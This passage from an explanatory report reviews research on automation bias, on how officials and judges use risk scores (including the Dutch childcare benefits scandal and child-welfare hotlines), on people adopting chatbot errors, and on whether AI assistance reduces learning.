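
Green and Chen's participants had no strong evidence against the score, but those in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) did. The study asked people in the Netherlands to act as members of a school board that could keep only two of its three new teachers. For each teacher, participants read a short evaluation by a human resources officer and saw a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted future performance with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe.

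To test for automation bias, the study had half of the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half read that consultants had. If people defer to machines in particular, more of the first group should have dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. The lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname for some participants, while for others she was called El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. The last two columns of the table cover only participants of Dutch descent.

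| Participants | Followed algorithm's score | Followed consultants' score | Followed score, Dutch name | Followed score, Moroccan-Dutch name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The experiments found no automation bias. The two groups of citizens followed the algorithm and the consultants about equally, and civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants. Whichever source the score came from, roughly nine in ten participants or more did not dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher, so a score labelled 95% accurate did not lead most of them to disregard a few sentences of contrary evidence. They may still have judged poorly, since a score that really was 95% accurate might have deserved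 more attention.

The evidence for selective adherence is weaker. Citizens followed the score more often when it counted against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, but the difference reaches the usual level of statistical significance only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered that prediction in advance, so the test is legitimate, but the two-sided p-value is 0.083. Most of the difference also came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. They followed it in 12.9% of cases for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% for the Dutch one. Among people who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The sample was too small to establish that the consultant and algorithm groups differed, but the experiment offers little direct evidence of selective adherence to algorithms.

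Civil servants showed the opposite pattern and were less likely to follow a low score for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible reason is that a national scandal about algorithms and discrimination had just brought down the Dutch government. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the preference for consultants over the algorithm was small and not statistically significant.

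The civil servants may also have wanted to look fair, especially since they belonged to a survey panel linked to the government. Nobody had run the experiment on civil servants before the scandal, so there is no way to separate the scandal's effect from that of professional training or the wish to look fair.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to flag applications for childcare benefits as high-risk, and nationality was one of the model's factors. Employees checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask parents for more information. The authority wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and demanded repayments, sometimes of tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke up. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government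 resigned the following month.

The model influenced which families came under suspicion, but it did not set the penalty. For years, the tax authority and the courts applied the law in a way that could make parents repay the whole allowance if they could not account for a small part of their childcare costs. A model that did not use nationality would have selected different families for the same harsh treatment. The committee blamed lawmakers and the courts as well as the tax authority.

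The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and officials' individual investigations were discriminatory. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call the scandal a textbook case of algorithmic bias meeting human bias, which seems fair. It is less clear that the scandal demonstrates selective adherence. We would need to know whether officials more readily cleared families with Dutch names than other families the model had scored just as highly.

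### When child-welfare staff see a wrong score

A technical fault in Allegheny County let researchers study how hotline staff responded to wrong scores, which would have been unethical to set up deliberately. For more than a year after its introduction, the tool sometimes miscalculated its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. Most errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done.

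The tool changed which reports county staff chose to investigate, although the share investigated stayed at about 45%. Among reports that scored high enough for the "mandatory" label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Staff could still dismiss a mandatory report if a supervisor approved.

Staff were also good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators opened a case in more than half of the underestimated reports they looked into, compared with 15% of the rest in that range, so the staff's suspicions had a basis. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labeled mandatory and 57% of those given that label by mistake.

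De-Arteaga and colleagues point to two likely reasons for these good results. Staff could still hear the call and look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, but cannot tell from their data.

Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County in which teams considered 207 reports, some of them with access to a score. Teams looked at the score only after reaching a view. If it matched their view, they treated it as confirmation and never questioned it. If it didn't match, they looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated them, and one caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The researchers found only two cases in which a score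 changed the decision, and no significant association between scores and decisions overall.

This looks like selective adherence in the broad sense, since the teams examined only the scores they disliked. But some of their objections were sound. The tool used a family's history and had no access to the new report, so it could not account for a child's fresh injury or a parent's recent relapse. Both times a team changed its mind, it acted on a report it had planned to dismiss because the score was high. No team in the transcripts dropped an investigation because of a low score.

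### Judges and the fear of blame

Judges also vary in how they use scores. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia that used risk scores to keep more low-risk offenders out of jail. The tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants, but incarceration rates barely changed, and some judges followed the recommendations much more closely than others. A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, as summarised by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, found that Kentucky's 2011 reform increased releases at first, but the effect almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low score if the defendant was Black.

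Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a risk level, which tools often provide together. Kentucky judges could already see whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. From June 2011 the state also recommended that they not require money for the release of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The calculation of risk stayed the same, so a change in decisions about these defendants, compared with high-risk ones, could show the effect of the recommendation.

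Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 50%. Part of this increase arose because the reform also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously done in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% among defendants close to the boundary between moderate and high risk. Albright also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges can have learned little about them from the risk level, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

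Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge. If a judge releases someone who is then rearrested, the judge can point out that the state advised it. Albright's findings do not necessarily conflict with the less encouraging studies, because Albright's data end in 2013 and cover whether judges required money bail, while those studies looked at releases over a longer period or at incarceration.

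The same protection can work in the other direction. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges in pretrial hearings who invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. In such cases the score may not have changed the judge's mind, but it makes the decision easier to defend. Experiments suggest that when people rely on a score can depend on who the defendant is. *Disparate Interactions*, by Green and Chen, reports an experiment in which members of the public were more likely to follow a score that was high for a Black defendant or low for a white one. A later paper by Green and Chen describes an experiment with 340 judges, in which seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthier one.

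### From scores to language models

All of these tools produced numbers, and most of the decisions date from before officials had language models. Experiments in which officials decide cases with a language model's help still seem scarce. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetically the case described the defendant, while sympathy influenced the judges. The study compared a model with judges, but didn't test what a judge would do after reading the model's opinion.

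The evidence from risk scores may be a poor guide to how language models will influence officials. Douglas County caseworkers could dismiss a score because the tool had not read the new report, but a language model can read the report and, unlike a bare score, give reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that more detail about the score might have helped Allegheny staff notice the fault, or might have discouraged them from looking at the original records. Officials who use language models will face that risk more often, because a well-written explanation can seem like a substitute for the file.

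### When officials follow a score

Officials seem most likely to follow a score when disagreeing has a downside for them or agreeing protects them. Allegheny and Douglas counties used similar tools, but Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest-scoring reports, while Douglas staff formed their own view first and could keep it. This difference probably partly explains why the tools changed decisions in Allegheny but hardly any in Douglas, although the counties differ in other ways and the Douglas sample is small.

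Officials are more likely to ignore a score when it is in the middle of the scale or when they have information that the tool lacks. This can be good judgment, as the Allegheny fault showed. Selective use is harder to detect. If an official cites a score only when it supports a decision they already favour, the records will show them agreeing with the tool. To find selective use, a department would have to compare how the official treats different kinds of people with the same score.

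A high rate of overrides may not prove that staff still think for themselves. Green and Chen's results suggest that people can reject individual scores and still give more weight to whatever the scores measure. Overrides also occur only in files that somebody opens, and in the housing example 94 of the 140 households in danger were in the 900 files that nobody opened.

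## Why people accept machine answers without checking

An official can read an AI summary of an eviction appeal in two minutes, but checking it against the two-hundred-page file might take an hour. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain the temptation to skip the check in terms of attention. They reviewed research on automation bias and complacency, which others had mostly studied separately. Complacency means watching an automated system less closely than it needs. It appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated work for their attention.

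One way to put this account is as a trade-off. Checking an answer is worth the trouble if:

chance of an error × chance that checking finds it × harm avoided > effort of checking

Few officials would work this out, but experience pushes them in the same direction. Suppose a full check takes an hour and always finds any error. If one summary in ten contains a serious error, the official finds one for every ten hours of checking. If the rate is one in a hundred, it takes a hundred hours. An official who has checked forty summaries and found nothing has spent a working week with no visible result, and will probably check the next one less carefully. A heavy caseload makes this worse, because each hour of checking takes time from another tenant's appeal.

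### Following an error and missing one

Automation bias takes two forms: acting on a machine's error and missing something the machine left out. An official relying on an AI summary of a case file makes the first mistake by repeating that a tenant missed four payments when the ledger shows three. The second occurs when the summary leaves out the landlord's letter and the official never looks for it. Checking the summary sentence by sentence would not reveal that omission.

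An organisation's practices can also encourage people to follow a system. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile systems contributed to three deaths. An automated aid made an error, and the organisation routinely left the system on its automated settings. An operator who wanted to question the machine had to both find the time and depart from normal procedure.

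Most of the experiments below test for errors of following, which are easier to study. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) acknowledge in *What is Human in Judgment?* that their experiment could not detect omissions, because participants could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation. This is a serious gap in the evidence on AI summaries.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind more easily than the right one. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

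Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. For each puzzle, the chatbot received hidden instructions, chosen at random, to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. It added a short explanation either way and presented the wrong answers confidently.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. The chatbot group opened it for just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These accuracy figures include the puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot.

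Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure probably overstates it, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones most likely to occur to people anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who thought "10 cents", asked the chatbot and read "10 cents" would count as surrendering, although the chatbot had only confirmed their mistake. The 15-point loss is a better measure of the harm because it reflects puzzles that people would otherwise have solved.

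Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers, from 65.3% for those working alone to 77.0%. Their confidence rose roughly twice as much as their accuracy, which averaged only about 51% because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one. Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as "System 3". Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents this as an update to a theory that assumed all thinking happens inside the human mind. Shaw and Nave's experiments do not test whether AI needs a separate category, because no participants received the same answers from a person.

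Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them a second opinion on most of their answers from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. People changed their answers most often for a human analyst with extensive testing and training, although they preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training. The Dutch school-board experiments also found that neither citizens nor civil servants deferred more to an algorithm than to a human adviser. Much of what looks like deference to machines may therefore be a more general willingness to take advice.

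### Deadlines, rewards and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a deadline did not make people rely more on the chatbot, as it should have if checking depends on time and attention. About half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. When people worked without the chatbot, the deadline reduced the share of puzzles they solved from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people under time pressure opened the chatbot slightly less often than the others, and they adopted its wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3% against 74.6%). They also adopted fewer of its right answers, perhaps because some ran out of time.

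A pooled analysis of the three experiments gives weak support for the attention account. Among people who consulted the chatbot and were given a wrong answer, the share who rejected it and solved the puzzle themselves fell by about 12 percentage points under the deadline, to 6.2%. The share who rejected it but made a different mistake rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. So most of the change came from people doing worse at the puzzles, and only a little from people accepting more of the chatbot's wrong answers. Half a minute on a single puzzle is also a poor imitation of office work, where an official has to divide attention among several tasks.

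Rewards and feedback had a clearer effect. In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also adopted slightly more of its right answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

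The experiment combined the rewards with the feedback, so it cannot show which mattered more. Even these participants adopted 58% of the wrong answers they received, although the feedback gave them several chances to notice that the chatbot made mistakes. Participants were just as sure of their answers when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

Few officials get feedback this quickly, if they get any. A tenant who loses an appeal because of a misleading summary may never find out why, and then the official won't either.

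### What fluent wording and reasons add

Shaw and Nave suggest that people scrutinise AI answers less because fluent, confident writing makes the answers seem authoritative. This is plausible, but their experiments did not compare polished answers with clumsy ones. Awkward or hesitant prose can be a sign that a human writer is unsure, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures, so the quality of the writing does little to help readers spot them.

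When an AI system gives reasons for its answer, they can make the answer easier to check or make checking seem unnecessary. An official might read an AI summary of a tenant's rent arrears. If the summary lists arrears of £1,240 because the March payment is missing, the official can look up March in the ledger. If it states that the tenant's illness does not explain the arrears because they follow a longer pattern, the official would have to compare the medical notes with several years of payments. The second reason is much harder to check, but the official may find it just as reassuring.

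According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs get people to check the answer themselves. Shaw and Nave propose that confidence scores might also help, but they did not test this.

### Whether accepting the answer is rational

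Someone could object that the participants in these experiments were making a sensible bet. Let p be the share of puzzles on which the AI is right. Access to it adds about 25 percentage points to accuracy on those puzzles and takes away about 15 on the others, so it breaks even when:

25p = 15(1 − p)

This gives 40p = 15, or p = 0.375. On these figures, access to the AI raises average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 37.5% of the time. The chatbot in the experiment exceeded that threshold even though the researchers had set it to be right on only half of the puzzles. An ordinary chatbot would have done far better, and participants had no reason at the start to expect deliberate errors.

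The objection is a good one, but the threshold depends on how accurate people are on their own. Someone who copies every answer is right exactly as often as the AI, so copying helps only if the AI is more accurate than they are. The third experiment shows how much the threshold can vary.

| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy of AI |
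|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, control | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The first row gives 36% instead of 37.5% because the exact loss was 14.3 points. The other two thresholds are rough, since each person in the third experiment did only one puzzle without the chatbot. Still, with rewards and feedback, people did well enough alone that a chatbot with 50% accuracy no longer helped them. By the same logic, an official who gets 95% of arrears totals right unaided would become less accurate by copying a system that gets 90% right.

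The calculation also leaves out the option of asking the AI and then checking its answer. Checking the answer to the bat-and-ball problem takes one addition. When a check is that easy, accepting the answer without one can be careless even if it is better than having no AI. And no one can work out p for a question with no answer key, such as how far illness should excuse arrears.

### Why better systems make errors harder to catch

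As a system improves, each check becomes less likely to find an error, so people have less reason to check. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People presumably stay more alert when accuracy varies because they see mistakes often enough to remember that the system makes them.

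A more accurate system can still be the right choice even if people check it less. Suppose the housing department's first AI system makes serious errors in 100 of every 1,000 summaries. Officials know this, check carefully and catch 60, so 40 get through. Its replacement makes only 20 errors per 1,000. Officials check very little and catch two, so 18 get through. Tenants are better off, even though the share of errors that officials catch has fallen from 60% to 10%.

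The danger comes when conditions change. If new eviction rules push the second system's error rate back up to 100 per 1,000, officials who still catch 10% will miss 90 errors, more than twice as many as with the first system. They may take a while to notice, because the summaries have been reliable in their recent experience. The errors that remain in a good system are also likely to be subtle, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

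### Who resists wrong answers

In the experiments by Shaw and Nave, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and adopted more of its wrong answers. This was the most consistent difference between participants. However, the researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so people's trust may partly have resulted from relying on the chatbot.

People who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called "need for cognition") were less affected by wrong answers. In the first experiment, this was partly because they opened the chatbot less. Once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes, though the larger pooled analysis found that they were. The pooled analysis also found that people who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were better at resisting wrong answers.

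Skill at the task also affects how readily people accept AI advice. In the aircraft study by Horowitz and Kahn, people who had failed every practice round changed their answers after more than 25% of AI recommendations, compared with 18% for people with perfect practice scores. This is sensible, because people who are worse at a task have more to gain from advice.

The same study found that people with moderate experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. On an index combining participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it, the estimated chance of a change was 20% at the bottom, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this reading, complete beginners are wary of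 AI, people with some experience trust it too much, and the most experienced know when to question it.

But these percentages include changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so a lower figure does not by itself mean better judgment. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. Of these participants' changes that affected accuracy, about half were improvements among people with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. However, few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

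Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. In only the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences. The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, which hardly affected the civilians.

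Military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish this because the cadets answered in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Even the civilians accepted far fewer wrong answers than the puzzle-solvers who consulted a chatbot. One likely reason is that everyone in the aircraft task had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, much as the child-welfare teams in Douglas County formed a view before looking at the score. The puzzle-solvers could ask the chatbot before thinking about the problem, and those who asked probably felt they needed help. None of these experiments varied only the order of answer and advice, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from committing first.

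### When people ignore good advice

People can also trust machines too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when avoiding them is the wrong choice. Shaw and Nave also cite research that found people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's on structured tasks.

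Aversion to machine advice can be as dangerous as automation bias. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

It is harder to tell how common aversion is. Kahn and colleagues report that both civilians and cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias. But they caution that their measure cannot separate people's distrust of the AI from confidence in their own answers.

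A bigger problem is that the measure seems to count people who agreed with the AI as having rejected its advice, so the true rate of aversion is probably much lower than 45%. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice. The advice was right in about half of these, roughly 258, and the study counts 229 rejections. But the cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, so in many of those rounds they had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to change.

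The puzzle experiments show more clearly what people lose by not using good advice. In the first, participants with the chatbot still got 29% of the puzzles wrong when it was set to give the right answer, mostly because they never asked it. A department that tested its staff only with planted errors would miss this loss and might praise officials who ignore the system. It would also need to count how often staff reject correct summaries.

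## Whether people learn less when AI helps

A new housing official learns to judge eviction appeals by working through them. The official reads a file, writes a summary, hears from a senior colleague that it left out the landlord's letter, and looks for letters in the next file. *A Preliminary Set of Principles to Support Learning* explains that learners have to rebuild knowledge themselves, because it does not pass intact from teacher to learner, and that AI makes this effort easy to skip.

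Practice also teaches people about their own abilities. An official who has summarised fifty files knows roughly how long one takes and which kinds they tend to get wrong. If an AI system writes the summary, the official makes no attempt and gets no feedback, because a senior colleague who checks it is correcting the AI's work. The official may still learn something from reading good summaries, as students do from worked examples. To find out whether people learn less overall, researchers have to test them without the AI.

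### Ten minutes with an assistant

Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In the first, participants faced 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group did the first 12 with an assistant based on GPT-5, which already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with 11 practice problems, and the third used reading questions like those in the SAT, a US college entrance test. Each session took about 15 minutes or less.

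Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows the results for the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
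| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The differences in problems solved are statistically significant in all three experiments. The difference in skipping is significant in the first and third but not in the second (p = 0.24), so the evidence that AI help makes people give up is less consistent than the evidence that they do worse.

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could meet that requirement by copying its answers. This rule and a check for inattention removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If none of the people removed could have solved any of the final problems, both full groups would have averaged about 55% and the gap would disappear.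 This assumption is extreme, but people who can't solve three fraction problems out of 12 would probably not have done well on three more.

Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment by screening people with a short pretest before anyone had AI. The share they excluded was then similar in both groups (11.7% and 12.9%). They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, in case the change on screen was itself distracting. The remaining six-point gap is the best estimate of the effect for fractions. The reading experiment had similar safeguards and a larger gap, but far fewer people.

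Ten minutes of help can't have made adults forget fractions, so the control group may have done better because they had more practice. Anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution, but people who copied right answers would seldom have seen it. Or the people who had used the assistant may have tried less hard once it was gone. Lower effort seems more likely to explain the reading results, since few adults become noticeably better readers in five questions.

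Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might stop trying. Instant answers may change how long people expect a task to take, so that unaided work feels harder. People who have not worked unaided may also not learn what they can do. The experiments did not test either idea. Giving up also had no consequences for the participants, whereas an official who skipped an appeal would soon face complaints.

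### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. Most of them (61%) had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 89% for those who did not use the assistant. Those who asked for answers also skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints.

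Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints doesn't. People who cared less about the task may have been more likely both to ask for answers and to give up later. The groups had similar pretest scores, but three easy problems are a poor measure of how hard someone will try on difficult ones.

People who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group solved 77%. Neither group used AI, so that 12-point gap must mostly reflect differences between people who choose to ignore an assistant and people in general. The gap between the control group and the answer-seekers is also 12 points, so differences between people could in principle account for all of it. Liu and colleagues caution that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

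### A tutor that withholds the answer

A better test is to decide in advance who can get answers and who gets only hints. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised problems and took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third group had a guarded version instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. The guarded version also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

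The figures below come from an earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The score in each of the two AI rows is the average score without AI plus the estimated effect of that tool.

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores about the same as without AI. It prevented the drop in exam scores, but its students learned no more than students with a textbook, even though they solved far more practice problems.

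The two tools differed in accuracy as well as in what they revealed. When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?", the students' most common message, it was right only 51% of the time. They conclude, however, that students did badly on the exam mainly because they used the chatbot as a "crutch", rather than because it taught them wrong methods. If wrong methods had been the main cause, students should have lost most on exam problems that matched the practice problems the chatbot usually got wrong, and there was little sign of this.

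Students who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the guarded tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. Both tools narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but the gap returned on the exam. A manager who judged trainees by their AI-aided work could likewise overestimate how much they had learned.

### Programmers learning a new tool

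In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a task closer to ordinary work. They asked 52 experienced programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a tool for writing programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Afterwards they all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

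Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in that group finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

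Typical programmers without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for typical programmers with AI. Some were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, and programmers had to learn how it works to fix them. The largest gap on the quiz was in questions about finding faults in code, a skill programmers need when they check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned by solving errors on its own. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not vary the number of errors to test it.

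Some people learned well with AI. Seven asked the assistant only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. The twelve people who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged between 24% and 39%, depending on how they used it. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, as they did in the fractions experiment.

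Employers may find it hard to get staff to practise without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers had to change recruitment sites and record participants' screens.

### Making help more expensive

Deducting points for help might discourage people from asking too soon. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* with 124 adults, who solved puzzles by placing six objects in order from five clues. Each solved puzzle earned one point. For 20 minutes in the middle of the experiment, some people could see where one object belonged by giving up either 0.1 or 0.18 points.

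People made an average of 6.67 requests at the low price and 3.33 at the high one. The difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak because it is significant only in a one-sided test with a lenient threshold of 10%. In the final phase, when nobody had help, all groups placed the objects about equally accurately. The group that had cheap help earlier took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the group that had expensive help and 92 for the group with no earlier help.

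The share of time a person spent working on a puzzle before asking for help, or without asking at all, predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. Each extra minute of independent work during the 20-minute phase was associated with a predicted 1.5% increase in later accuracy and a 2.5% reduction in solving time. The researchers did not control how long people worked before asking, so this does not show that independent work caused the improvement. Still, it suggests that a department that only counted how often trainees consulted an AI system would miss the behaviour that matters. Wu and colleagues also found that performance with AI led to overestimates of how well people would later do without it.

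### Trials in which AI improved learning

Other experiments have found that AI can teach people well. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi tested tutoring with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. Pupils who got a mathematics question wrong received either a pre-written hint or an online chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, with a person checking every message before the pupil saw it.

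The most useful measure is how often pupils could answer the first question on the next topic before getting any help with it. They succeeded 66.2% of the time after a session with LearnLM, 60.7% after one with a human tutor and 56.2% after a pre-written hint. LearnLM's advantage over the hint is well established. Its 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is less certain, because the plausible range is from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

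LearnLM had instructions to ask questions that would lead pupils to find their own mistakes. The supervising tutors approved about three-quarters of its messages with trivial edits or none. They stepped in most often to move the conversation along, because pupils grew frustrated with having to explain answers they already understood. Without supervision, LearnLM might have taught as well on average but frustrated more pupils.

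Evidence from other subjects is also encouraging. Students in an undergraduate physics course learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class, according to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a mathematics study of 274 people in which AI-written hints produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% without help. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined several trials in simulated surgery and found AI tutoring equal to expert teaching on one measure and slightly better on another, though the second result has low certainty.

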